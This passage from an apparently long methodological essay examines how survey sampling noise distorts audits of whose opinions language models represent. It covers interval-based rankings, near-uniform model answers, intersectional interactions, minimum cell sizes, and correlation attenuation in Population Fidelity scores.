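This rule can miss small groups that are badly represented, as Czolgowski and Iyasele acknowledge. Suppose the intervals are roughly symmetrical. A group of 10 with a distance of 0.40 and an interval 0.30 wide then has a lower end of 0.25, while a group of 300 with a distance of 0.30 and an interval 0.05 wide has a lower end of about 0.275. The larger group ranks as worse although its measured distance is smaller. To make the list, the smaller group would need a distance above 0.42.

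Czolgowski and Iyasele dropped nine of the 72 combinations of the study's four attributes because each had fewer than 10 respondents, so those groups can't appear on the list. Seven of the nine were American.

The order within the list is also uncertain. Bielik's worst group was American men aged 30–49 with a medium level of education, at a distance of 0.365 (interval 0.339 to 0.391). That interval includes the distances of the next two groups, 0.355 and 0.340.

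Training on the five American groups reduced Bielik's average distance from them by 16.8%. Groups selected for bad scores often seem to improve when they are measured again, but sampling error in the survey can't explain this improvement, because the same answers served as the reference before and after training. The training also made the model about 50% worse for Chinese groups on average, and its five worst groups were now all older Chinese people.

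Ranking by the lower end suits a developer who wants to work only on problems that are almost certainly real, but the upper end is more useful for deciding which groups need more survey respondents, because it identifies groups that might be very badly represented.

### Groups whose answers are close to uniform

Noise can't explain the low scores of people aged 65 and over in OpinionQA, because that group is large. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer another explanation that has little to do with whose opinions a model learned. They gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey on subjects such as work, education and health insurance. The models strongly favoured some answers for reasons unrelated to the questions, such as being labelled A. After the researchers corrected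 for this by shuffling the answers, the models tended towards giving every option the same probability. Such a model appears to match whichever group's answers are spread most evenly.

The pattern doesn't depend on survey noise. In an earlier version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 39 models with each US state, using census data from about 3.2 million people. The states with the most varied answers looked best represented, however the model was trained. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of 25 questions.

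They found the same pattern in OpinionQA's polls. Among the income, ideology and religious groups, answers were closest to uniform for people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the groups that the untuned models had matched best in the 2023 study. Answers from people aged 65 and over and widowed people were the furthest from uniform within their categories. This explains the results for untuned models well, but it is less certain for OpenAI's tuned models, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out of this test because of the cost.

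A model that did the opposite, putting all its probability on one option, would score better on different groups. Suppose one group splits 30–25–25–20 over four ordered options and another splits 60–20–15–5. The table gives the OpinionQA scores of two crude models for these groups.

| Model | Divided group | More united group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives every option 25% | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Always gives the group's median answer | 0.68 | 0.78 |

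The uniform model seems to represent the divided group better, and the single-answer model the united group. Both rankings come from how answers are distributed within each group. A model that always gave the wrong answer could do badly with either group.

Survey noise changes these scores unevenly. With only 20 respondents per group, the uniform model's average score for the divided group falls from 0.95 to 0.91, because the small sample looks less even than the group is. Its score for the united group stays at 0.72, since the true distance is too large for noise to add much. Noise therefore narrows the gap between the two scores. But if two groups had the same even spread of opinion, the smaller one would look worse represented.

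For the single-answer model, noise doesn't change the average scores. Its distance from the group is a weighted sum of the survey shares, so errors in either direction cancel. Text-davinci-003 is close to this case, so its group scores may be noisy, but small samples hardly bias them downwards.

The uniform explanation fits newer models less well. In SimBench, a score of 0 means that a model is as far from the human answers as a uniform guess, and 100 means a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The score measures only how far a model is from the human answers, so a confident model with partly wrong answers could get the same result. It therefore doesn't support Hu and colleagues' claim that the best model's predictions are closer to uniform than to the human answers. Ten of the 45 models scored below 0, so they were further from the human answers than a uniform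 guess.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 untuned models with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided and disappeared at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, beyond which tuning made scores worse. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo matched people less well on divided questions, which is also the opposite of what a uniform model would show. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that two of their three models did best on Chinese groups because 52% of Chinese respondents gave the same answer. But a group with concentrated answers is easy to match only if the model favors the same answer. Qwen3-4B mostly answered 7 or 8 where the most common Chinese answer was 1, and its average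 distance for Chinese groups was the largest in the study.

Tuned models may therefore score better on groups whose members agree, and untuned models on groups that are divided. None of these studies tested the newest models, but researchers can easily check them by scoring a uniform guess and a single-answer model against each group, using the same survey shares. If either baseline's scores put the groups in nearly the same order as the real model's scores, the ranking is weak evidence about whose opinions the model has learned. SimBench's comparison with a uniform guess doesn't rule out this problem, because it divides by an average over the whole dataset, so the distribution of a group's answers still affects its score.

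## Intersectional groups: real interaction or small samples

Most of the rankings above compare groups defined by one attribute. With intersectional subgroups, it also matters whether a researcher can predict their opinions from their separate attributes. For example, the answers of women and of Black adults, which polls have plenty of, may be enough to predict what Black women think. Otherwise, the researcher needs Black women's own answers, and a poll has far fewer of those.

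### Additive and interactive opinion

Opinion is additive when a combined group's result equals a starting point plus the separate effect of each attribute. It is interactive when something is left over. In this invented example, the table shows how many people agree with a statement:

| | White | Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 40% | 55% |
| Women | 55% | 70% if additive, 80% if interactive |

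White women are 15 points above White men, and so are Black men. Addition therefore predicts 40 + 15 + 15 = 70% for Black women. If 80% of them agree, the interaction is 10 points. It is also the difference between two gender gaps, 25 points among Black respondents and 15 among White respondents:

interaction = (Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

Many researchers instead fit an additive model to the whole sample. This leaves a smaller remainder because Black women's answers also raise the averages for women and for Black adults. If the four groups are the same size, the fitted model predicts 77.5% for Black women, so only 2.5 of the 10 points remain. If Black adults are 12% of the sample and half of each race are women, 4.4 points remain. A paper that reports small departures from additivity may be using this measure.

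Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If 60% of White men and 80% of both White women and Black men agree with a statement, adding the gender and race differences predicts that 100% of Black women agree. Multiplying the effects on the odds (the share who agree divided by the share who don't) predicts 91%. If 91% of Black women do agree, there is an interaction of −9 percentage points when measured in shares but none when measured in odds.

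### Sixteen times the respondents

The four shares in the interaction formula come from different people, so their sampling variances add up. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual answers, which is 50 points on an evenly split yes/no question. With N respondents in four equal groups, each share has a variance of σ²/(N/4), and the four together give

standard error of the interaction = 4σ/√N

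The average gender gap (the main effect) compares two halves of the sample. Its variance is 2 × σ²/(N/2), so its standard error is 2σ/√N, half that of the interaction.

In the interactive example, the interaction is 10 points, half the average gender gap of 20, and its standard error is twice as large. Measuring it with the same relative precision therefore takes 4² = 16 times as many respondents. Gelman (2018) works through this case in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. A survey has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance level when the effect is 2.8 times its standard error. That takes about 200 respondents for the gender gap and about 3,100 for the interaction.

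A survey just large enough to detect the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size, because only an overestimate can reach significance.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. In a follow-up with the same title, Gelman (2023) notes that the factor falls to 4 if the interaction is as large as the main effect. It falls to 1 if the interaction is twice as large, as when one group has a gap of 40 points and the other has none. By the same logic, an interaction among three attributes that is a quarter the size of the main effect would need 256 times as many respondents, or about 50,000 people here.

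Groups in real polls also differ in size. In the sample of 5,000 described earlier, about 330 respondents would be Black women and 270 Black men. The interaction between being Black and being a woman would then have a standard error of 4.4 points, compared with 2.8 points for four equal groups. Among people over 65, with about 57 Black women and 46 Black men, the standard error would be 10.4 points. Even if race and gender did not interact in that age group, a question that split respondents evenly would show an apparent interaction of about 8 points on average, in one direction or the other.

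### Real opinion in 15 Pew polls

A single interaction is hard to measure, but data on many questions and groups can show whether opinion is roughly additive overall. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used 15 Pew polls, with groups of at least 20 people who share up to three attributes out of age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. They compared these groups' answers with 21 million simulated answer distributions from eight models.

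Their basic measure is a group's tilt, the share of the group that chose an answer minus the share of the population that did. For example, 34% of the population but 12% of people earning $100,000 or more said they worried a lot about paying bills, a tilt of −22 points on that answer. If opinion is additive, the tilt of Black Republicans is the tilt of Black people plus the tilt of Republicans.

For every two-attribute group with at least 100 respondents on a question, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the sum of the two single tilts or the better of the two was closer in direction to the group's actual tilt. The sum won in 44.4% of 236,752 cases. Noise favors the single tilts in this comparison, because whichever of the two happens to fit better is used. They therefore simulated a population in which tilts add exactly, with groups of the same sizes, and there the sum won in 49.3%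 of cases. With at least 200 respondents, the sum won in 47.8% of cases for real groups and 52.5% for simulated ones.

They attribute the remaining five points to noise, but the simulation already includes the noise of a simple random sample, and the gap barely shrinks in larger groups. Small real interactions could explain the gap. So could survey weights, which make the real results noisier than those from a simple random sample.

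Their other tests also suggest that any interactions are small. When they fitted how much of each single tilt to use, the median was 0.95 of both. The groups were also no further from the population than addition predicts. Adding the real single-attribute tilts to the population's answers gave predictions that differed from the real two-attribute groups by an average of 0.062 in total variation distance. A perfect model would differ by about 0.060, roughly half the 0.120 they found between random halves of such groups.

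That comparison makes addition look more accurate than it is, because Black Republicans are also among the Black people and the Republicans used to predict their answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated it with separate halves of the respondents, and the distance was 0.106. Even a perfect prediction would have had an average distance of about 0.095 from the half-samples. Subtracting the square of 0.095 from the square of 0.106 and taking the square root leaves roughly 0.05, which includes both real interactions and sampling error in the single-attribute results.

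These averages don't rule out a strong interaction in a few groups or on a few questions, and the direction test leaves out groups with fewer than 100 respondents.

### How much distinctiveness noise can create

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that groups defined by three attributes are 2.5 times as distinctive as groups defined by one, measured by the squared distance between a group's answers and the population's. The squared distance averaged 0.0082 for one attribute, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. In unsquared distance, the increase from one attribute to three is about 1.6-fold.

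If three attributes each had a tilt of the same size in unrelated directions, adding the tilts would triple the squared distance compared with one attribute alone, so this growth is not evidence of interaction.

However, it could have come from noise. Sampling error adds Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n to a group's squared distance, or 0.70/n on the 40–30–20–10 question. The table uses invented group sizes to show what a researcher would measure if real distinctiveness did not grow.

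| Attributes | Respondents | Real squared distance | Added by noise | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0082 | 0.0007 | 0.0089 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.0082 | 0.0035 | 0.0117 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.0082 | 0.0140 | 0.0222 |

Shrinking the groups from 1,000 people to 50 is enough to produce the whole 2.5-fold increase. The noise in the Pew groups was probably lower. The distances between random halves imply that noise added about 0.0025 for groups defined by one attribute and 0.0088 for groups defined by three, at least in groups of 40 or more. If real distinctiveness were constant, that noise would make the three-attribute groups look about 1.6 times as distinctive as the one-attribute groups, and somewhat more once groups of 20 to 39 are included.

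The published figures already have this noise subtracted, question by question. Rennard and Xypolopoulos put the average design effect at 1.8 to 2.0, so a correction that treats respondents as a simple random sample removes too little noise. But even if the correction had missed as much noise as the amounts above, distinctiveness would still have doubled. They also report growth by factors of 2.1 to 4.6 within each of the 35 possible combinations of three attributes, so the growth does not come from comparing different kinds of attributes. It is almost certainly real, though its size is less certain.

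### How models combine two attributes

The models did not combine attributes the way they combine in real groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared each model's error for a two-attribute persona with its errors for each attribute separately. If a model accounted for both attributes, its error for the persona should combine the two separate errors. Instead, for 75.3% to 81.2% of group-question pairs, depending on the model, the persona's error was closer to one attribute's error alone than to the combination.

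These percentages also need benchmarks. Given GPT-4o-mini's own errors and random variation, the better single attribute would win in 40.3% of cases if the model added attributes perfectly and in 84.3% if it used only one. The actual figure was 78.4%, which is 87% of the way from the first benchmark to the second.

A model that misjudges the whole population carries that error into every group, so adding two groups' errors counts it twice and distorts the comparison. After Rennard and Xypolopoulos removed the double counting, the models were still 80% to 95% of the way to using a single attribute. With three attributes, the full sum fit best in at most 10% of cases, compared with about 67% expected from a truly additive model.

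Prompting did not help. Telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both identities or reason step by step changed almost nothing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 relied even more on one attribute. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, did no better than the older ones on the two polls used to test them.

Some of these findings need precise human data and others need none:

| Finding | Human answers it uses | Effect of survey noise |
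| --- | --- | --- |
| Real opinion is roughly additive | Groups with one and two attributes | Large, so the test needs a simulated benchmark |
| Real groups grow more distinctive | Groups with one to three attributes | Large, but subtracted |
| One attribute explains the model's error best | Groups with one and two attributes | Small: 78.4% falls to 77.3% with at least 200 respondents |
| GPT-4o-mini's tilts rarely add up | None | None |
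| Models neglect race and religion compared with people | Groups with one and two attributes | Possibly large |

The cleanest evidence that GPT-4o-mini neglects one attribute comes from repeating the direction test on the model's own tilts, meaning how its answers for a group differ from its answers for an average American. The sum won in 9.3% of cases, compared with 29.7% for an additive model with the same run-to-run noise. The survey was used only to determine which groups were large enough to include.

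The claim about race and religion has a weaker basis. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report that models keep race 9.5 percentage points less often than they should, and religion 5 points less often. By their definition, a model should keep the attribute whose group is further from the population in the survey, measured by raw distance. On the 40–30–20–10 question, noise alone produces an average distance of 0.066 for a group of 100 and 0.013 for a group of 2,500. The average raw distance was 0.088 for religious groups and 0.039 for men and women. Noise will therefore sometimes make small racial and religious groups look like the stronger influence.

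When a persona combined two attributes, race prevailed 39% of the time and religion 35%, compared with 63% for age. These figures come only from the models' answers, and they support the part of the claim that models give race and religion little weight. How much more weight models should give them depends on noisy survey data.

Noise also affects whether models appear to do worse on unusual combinations. Republican atheists had a raw error of 0.277. Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtract 0.099 for noise, leaving 0.178, which is lower than the error for a typical group. Subtracting the squared noise from the squared error and taking the square root would leave about 0.26. Their conclusion that unusual combinations are no harder for models therefore relies mostly on groups with at least 100 respondents, where they found almost no relationship between error and rarity.

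### When addition looks like interaction

Many audits call a result intersectional if a combined group fares worse than the groups defined by each of its attributes alone. The attributes' separate effects can produce this pattern by adding up, without any interaction. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If it rates a Muslim woman higher on both by the same amounts, she is 5 points from the baseline by Pythagoras' theorem, which is further than either attribute alone would put her, even though the effects only add.

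Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets with real main effects but no interactions, each with 738 two-attribute groups. The usual criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66 groups per dataset as showing interactions. Its accompanying significance test shuffled identity labels at random, which removes every effect of identity, so it could not distinguish additive effects from interactions. Their own method compares each group with the additive prediction and tests the difference against simulated data that keep the main effects. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 groups per dataset and found 84% of the interactions they later added.

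They then asked 13 open models to rate the personality and mental health of invented Indian personas. On average, the usual criterion flagged 52 groups per model and their method flagged 22, with only about nine flagged by both. The experiment used no human survey, so survey noise did not affect these results. A researcher who applied the usual criterion to small survey groups would have survey noise as well as the criterion's own problem, because noise also makes the combined group look further away than its larger parent groups.

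### What multilevel analyses find

Health and education researchers often study interactions with a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. The researcher first estimates how much of the variation in an outcome lies between intersectional groups, separately from variation between individuals. The researcher then adds the main effects of each attribute to see how much of the variation between groups they explain, and whatever remains is interaction.

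*The Statistical Advantages of MAIHDA for Estimating Intersectional Inequalities* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports that additive effects explain 60% to 95% of the variation between groups in most applications. In its example of reading scores for 5,451 German students, additive effects explained 91% of the variation between 40 groups defined by gender, immigrant status, parents' education and parents' occupation. Six groups were at least 10 points from the additive prediction, but the difference was statistically significant for only one, the group with the highest predicted score. With 40 groups and ordinary 95% intervals, chance alone would produce about two significant differences, so even that one may not be real.

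The other 9% of the variance can still matter, because it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 reading points, compared with 42 for all differences between the groups.

Small samples can hide interactions of that kind. *Intersectional inequalities in mental health by education, income, gender, and age* analyses 53 Dutch groups with between 1 and 66 people. Differences between groups made up 5.0% of the variation in mental health, and only 0.1% remained after the researchers included main effects. But the median group had 15 to 19 people. Suppose interactions accounted for a tenth of the variation between groups, or 0.5% of the total. With 53 groups of 15, the standard error of the estimated interaction share would be about 1.3% of the total, so a result near zero is compatible with both no interaction and one of fairly ordinary size.

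MAIHDA also pulls the estimates for small groups towards the additive prediction (shrinkage). Evans and colleagues point out that this protects against false positives but can hide real interactions in small groups, and that an overall figure can miss a strong interaction in a single group. They add that finding no interaction does not disprove intersectionality, which is a theory about how people experience overlapping forms of disadvantage. Those experiences may not produce an interaction in a particular outcome.

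False alarms are also possible. When Rahul and colleagues rounded answers to a questionnaire scale, as real surveys do, MAIHDA flagged at least one group in 29 of 30 datasets with no planted interactions, while their own method did so in 20% of the datasets. Rounding itself creates a few small interactions, which explains some of MAIHDA's flags.

### Minimum cell sizes

Researchers usually deal with noisy groups by setting a minimum number of respondents per group. The table shows how four such minimums would affect the tutorial dataset from Evans and colleagues, which imitates a large US health survey. The dataset has 33,000 simulated people in 384 groups defined by sex, race, education, income and age.

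| Minimum respondents | Standard error at 50% for the smallest group allowed | One person's share of its result | Groups that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15.8 points | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 5% | 81% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 2% | 53% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1% | 28% |

A minimum of 20 respondents per group mainly prevents a handful of people from determining the result. It suits analyses that average over many groups and correct for noise, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos do. With 50 respondents, a 20-point difference between a model and a group on a single question is probably real, but a 10-point difference may well be noise. With 100, the margin of error is still about 10 points before weighting. None of these minimums is enough for estimating an interaction on a single question, because even with 100 respondents in each of four groups, the interaction's margin of error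 is about 20 points.

A minimum group size does not exclude people at random. In the national sample of 5,000, a minimum of 100 would exclude Black women over 65 but keep White women of the same age. Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the very small groups all belong to one minority.

In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, raising the minimum group size from 20 to 100 removed about 30% of the two-attribute cases. An average over the remaining cases describes larger groups, and it can improve simply because the excluded cases had higher noise floors. A developer who reads only that average has no reason to check how the model represents the excluded groups, so the choice of minimum partly determines whose misrepresentation counts.

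Excluding small groups can also hide a real interaction. Rahul and colleagues required at least 50 personas per group, which left 47 combinations of caste and social class untested. In a separate experiment, they changed only the caste and class labels in otherwise identical personas and found an interaction between the two in 12 of the 13 models. They could do this because their personas were invented. Researchers surveying real people can at least set the minimum group size before seeing the scores, apply it to the effective sample size, and publish the excluded groups' results with their margins of error.

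## How noise weakens measured patterns across groups

A researcher can test whether a model reproduces the pattern across many groups instead of judging each small group separately. A model might put every group's trust in other people ten points too low and still rank the groups correctly from most to least trusting. Pattern scores, which are usually correlations between the model's results and the survey's, reward the correct ranking. Sampling error makes these correlations too small, even though it makes the gaps between groups look too large.

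### Reliability and attenuation

Suppose a survey covers many groups of 39 people, each roughly evenly split on a question. The groups' true shares have a standard deviation of 6 points, and each measured share has a standard error of 8 points. Reliability is the share of the variation between measured results that reflects real differences:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

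Here it is 36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36, so almost two thirds of the variation between the survey results is noise.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out what this does to a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A model that gives the exact population share for every group has a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, but its observed correlation with this survey is √0.36, or 0.6. Statisticians call this loss attenuation. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of proteins in yeast, gives the derivation. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations. Independent errors cancel out of the covariance on average, but they enlarge both standard deviations.

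If the researcher samples answers from the model instead of reading its exact probabilities, the model's results also have a reliability below 1. The last column assumes one sampled answer per survey respondent.

| Respondents per group | Reliability of the survey results | Perfect model, exact probabilities | Perfect model, sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
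| 100 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 39 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Reliability also depends on how much the groups truly differ. If the true standard deviation across groups were 16 points instead of 6, groups of 39 would give a reliability of 0.8. The same survey can therefore test a model well on religion but poorly on a question that all groups answer similarly.

### Machine bias and Population Fidelity

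In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) tested models on four World Values Survey questions, which covered happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They used three survey waves between 1995 and 2018 in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. Within each country and wave, they divided respondents by sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and merged rare combinations until every cell had at least 20 people. This left 687 cells (639 for ideology, because one Russian wave omitted that question).

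They found that the models' answers to a given question varied too little between cells and were badly wrong, with the direction of the error changing from topic to topic. They call this pattern "machine bias" to distinguish it from the more familiar idea that models consistently favour certain social groups. Most predictions were mediocre or worse on a scale where a Wasserstein distance below 0.05 counts as very good.

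That standard is strict for cells this small. If happiness answers split 30%, 50%, 15% and 5% across the four options, even a perfect model would have an average distance of about 0.046 from the answers of a 39-person cell and 0.064 from those of a 20-person cell. But noise can't explain the AI models' poor results, because a simple linear model that predicted each cell's answers from its demographics did better against the same noisy data.

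da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced this work and split the problem into three measures:

- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average distance between a model's answers and the survey's in the same cell.
- **Adaptability** compares how far apart the cells are. It is the median distance between two model cells divided by the median distance between two survey cells. If the ratio exceeds 1, they invert it, so doubling the survey's differences costs as much as halving them.
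- **Structure** compares which cells are far apart. With 687 cells there are 235,641 pairs, and structure is the rank correlation between the pairs' distances in the survey and in the model. Negative values count as 0.

The overall Population Fidelity Score is the cube root of the product of the three component scores, so a model that scores 0 on structure scores 0 overall, however accurate it is.

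da Silva and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, each as released and after training on German or Mexican survey answers. They also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two sets of answers from the older Mixtral-8x7B. Counting questions and methods of collecting answers separately, this gave 164 runs. Median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06, and structure was the weakest of the three measures in 159 runs.

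The high accuracy means little, because predicting the survey's overall average for every cell, with no demographic information, matched or beat the model's accuracy in 157 of the 164 runs. This baseline has an advantage, since it takes the average from the survey itself while a model has to estimate it. Noise in the cells also limits how far a model can improve on the baseline. On happiness, the baseline's accuracy is 0.90, and a perfect model would reach only about 0.94 to 0.95. Still, the typical model did worse than the baseline, even though both faced the same noise.

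### The distance between two identical cells

Each sampled run used 26,981 prompts, one per survey respondent, for an average of 39 people per cell. Cells that small would look different even if the groups they represent held the same opinions overall.

Sampling noise can make two cells look different even when their populations both split 30–50–15–5 on happiness. With 39 respondents in each cell, the differences between their cumulative shares have standard errors of 10.4, 9.1 and 4.9 points. Multiplying the sum of these errors by 0.8 and dividing by 3 gives an average distance of 0.065 between the cells, with a median of about 0.06. With 20 respondents in each, the median would be about 0.08. The median distance between cells in the real survey was 0.115.

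Noise therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the typical squared distance between cells, since every cell has at least 20 people and the average is 39. The next table shows how this noise affects adaptability on happiness.

| | If all cells had 39 people | If all cells had 20 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median distance from noise alone | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Median distance without noise | 0.10 | 0.08 |
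| Adaptability of a perfect model, exact probabilities | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Adaptability of a model that ignores demographics, sampled answers | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the third row, even a perfect model seems to compress the differences between groups by 15% to 30%, because the survey's differences are partly noise, which the model correctly leaves out. Mixtral's cells had a median distance of 0.033, which is 29% of the survey's figure. Removing the noise from the survey raises that share to between 33% and 42%, so most of Mixtral's compression is real.

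In the last row, the model gives every cell the same odds, but the researcher draws one answer per respondent. The draws differ by chance, and if the model's answers are as varied as people's, it gets credit for half or more of the survey's variation. Token probabilities don't have this problem. da Silva and colleagues collected answers both ways and advise against comparing adaptability across the two methods. For one model, Qwen3-VL-2B, they published both figures for five versions of the model on four questions. The sampled answers showed more variation between cells in 17 of the 20 cases. (The three exceptions were versions trained on a single "correct" answer for each question. A model that nearly always gives the same answer has little sampling noise.)

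One of the five versions, trained on the SubPOP data, shows both effects of sampling. On happiness, its ratio rose from 0.19 with token probabilities to 0.49 with sampled answers, while its structure fell from 0.11 to 0.04. Sampling added differences, but between the wrong cells. The two methods also used different sampling temperatures, which may explain some of the change.

### Could noise explain a structure of 0.06?

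Structure suffers more from noise than an ordinary correlation does, because it compares distances between pairs of cells. On a yes/no question, the distance is the absolute difference between two shares. If the cells' results are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.6 between the model's shares and the survey's becomes a rank correlation of only 0.25 between their distances. For weak correlations, structure is roughly 0.6 times the squared correlation. A perfect model would have these structure scores:

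| Reliability of the survey results | Exact probabilities | Sampled answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

If the survey cells had a reliability of 0.36, a perfect model with sampled answers would be hard to tell from the typical model in the study. Whether this happens depends on how reliable the actual cells are, and da Silva and colleagues give no ceiling that allows for survey noise. They repeated the sampled runs three times and found that structure usually changed by little more than 0.01, but every run used the same survey answers, so the repeats don't measure survey noise.

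The published figures allow a rough estimate for social trust, a question with two options. The baseline's accuracy of 0.867 means that cells differ from the overall average by 13.3 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 16.6. A version of Qwen3-VL-2B that gave nearly every cell the same answer had an accuracy of 0.35, so about 35% of people must have chosen that answer. These figures give a standard error of about 7 points for a cell of 39 respondents and 10 for a cell of 20. Reliability is then between 0.6 and 0.8, and a perfect model should score 0.46 to 0.69 on structure with exact probabilities, or 0.25 to 0.50 with sampled answers.

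Noise therefore can't explain a value as low as 0.06 on this question. If the model's answers are about as reliable as the survey's, correcting for attenuation would raise 0.06 to between 0.08 and 0.18. If a model's answers barely differ across cells, its sampled answers are less reliable and the corrected value could be higher.

The question on religious attendance provides more direct evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra had an overall score of 0.726 on it. No model's accuracy with sampled answers was above 0.833 on this question, and adaptability can't exceed 1, so Terra's structure score must have been at least 0.726³ / 0.833, or 0.46. The survey data must be reliable enough to allow that score, so the several smaller models that scored 0 on the same question and cells really did miss the pattern.

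Happiness and ideology are harder to judge. No published result for either comes close to Terra's result on religion. The models may be poor, the cells may differ too little to measure, or both. The overall median is weak evidence about the best current models, since 96 of the 164 runs used versions trained on German or Mexican answers and most of the rest used fairly small models.

A structure of 0.06 is also less bad than it looks. On a yes/no question, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 or −0.3 between the model's shares and the survey's. Structure can't distinguish the two because distances have no direction. Suppose 30%, 40% and 60% of three groups trust other people, and a model puts them at 60%, 50% and 30%. The model reverses the order of the groups but gets every distance between them right, so its structure and adaptability are both 1. Its accuracy is 0.77, and its Population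 Fidelity Score is 0.92, well above any published for a real model. da Silva and colleagues take correlations near zero between the distances to mean that structure is absent rather than reversed, but a complete reversal would give a correlation near 1. Researchers who use this score should also check the plain correlation between the two sets of group results.

Small overall scores also need careful interpretation because a slight change in structure can shift them considerably. With an accuracy of 0.83 and an adaptability of 0.5, raising structure from 0 to 0.01 lifts the score from 0 to 0.16, and a change in structure that small can happen by chance between two runs of the same model. In 19 of 72 model-question combinations, the score dropped to 0 in at least one of the three runs. Da Silva and colleagues warn against reading near-zero scores as a ranking.

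Noise also complicates their comparisons between demographic groups. They recalculated the scores within each group and found the lowest average among students (0.17) and the highest among people aged 75 and over (0.32). They urge caution because these groups contain few cells. Differences in reliability also complicate the comparison, because a model that is equally good for two groups will score lower in the one whose opinions vary less from cell to cell.

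Comparisons of the same cells before and after training are safer, because both versions of the model are scored against the same noisy survey data. Training on Mexican answers moved the models closer to Mexico's average by 0.038, while their fidelity score within Mexico fell by 0.010. Noise could still hide a modest improvement in structure.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses a different pattern score. It takes ten groups' average answers to 193 questions, calculates how strongly each pair of questions correlates across the groups, and checks whether a model reproduces those 18,528 correlations. Survey noise should matter much less because the groups are broad, such as men, women or Germans. But each correlation is calculated from only ten points, so an error in one group's answers can shift thousands of correlations. Neither persona prompts nor training on text from each group reproduced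 the human pattern.

### Correcting for survey noise

Reversing Spearman's formula means dividing an observed correlation by √(reliability of x × reliability of y), so the researcher needs to know both reliabilities. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling estimate them with split halves. They asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting at a party, and compared the answers with survey averages based on a median of 54 ratings each.

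They split each society's respondents into two halves and correlated the halves' averages across societies for each scenario. Because each half has only half the respondents, they then applied the Spearman–Brown formula, which converts the correlation h between two halves into the reliability of the full sample:

reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full sample has a reliability of 0.75. Correcting a correlation of 0.50 with the half-sample figure by mistake would mean dividing by √0.6 instead of √0.75, which gives 0.65 instead of 0.58.

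In this survey, a model that gave the true averages would reach an average correlation of 0.90. The real models were far below that. The table lists their correlations as measured, after correcting for the survey's noise alone (dividing by 0.90), and as Eriksson and colleagues report them, with a further correction for differences between repeated model answers.

| Model | Measured | Corrected for survey noise | Corrected for both |
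| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Survey noise explains very little of the models' poor results, and very little of why they understate differences between societies. Those differences were 43% to 49% as large in the models as in the survey, or 47% to 54% after correcting the survey's spread for noise.

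The last column also shows one way a correction can make a model look better than it would in actual use. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 perform about equally well before correction, but GPT-5.4 scores much higher in the last column because its answers varied more from one request to the next. The corrected figure estimates how well the model would do if a researcher averaged an unlimited number of its answers. A researcher who averages five, as in this study, gets less accurate results. Correcting only for the survey's noise is therefore better for judging how well a model performs in actual use. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between psychological scales in people and in models, also corrects only the human side.

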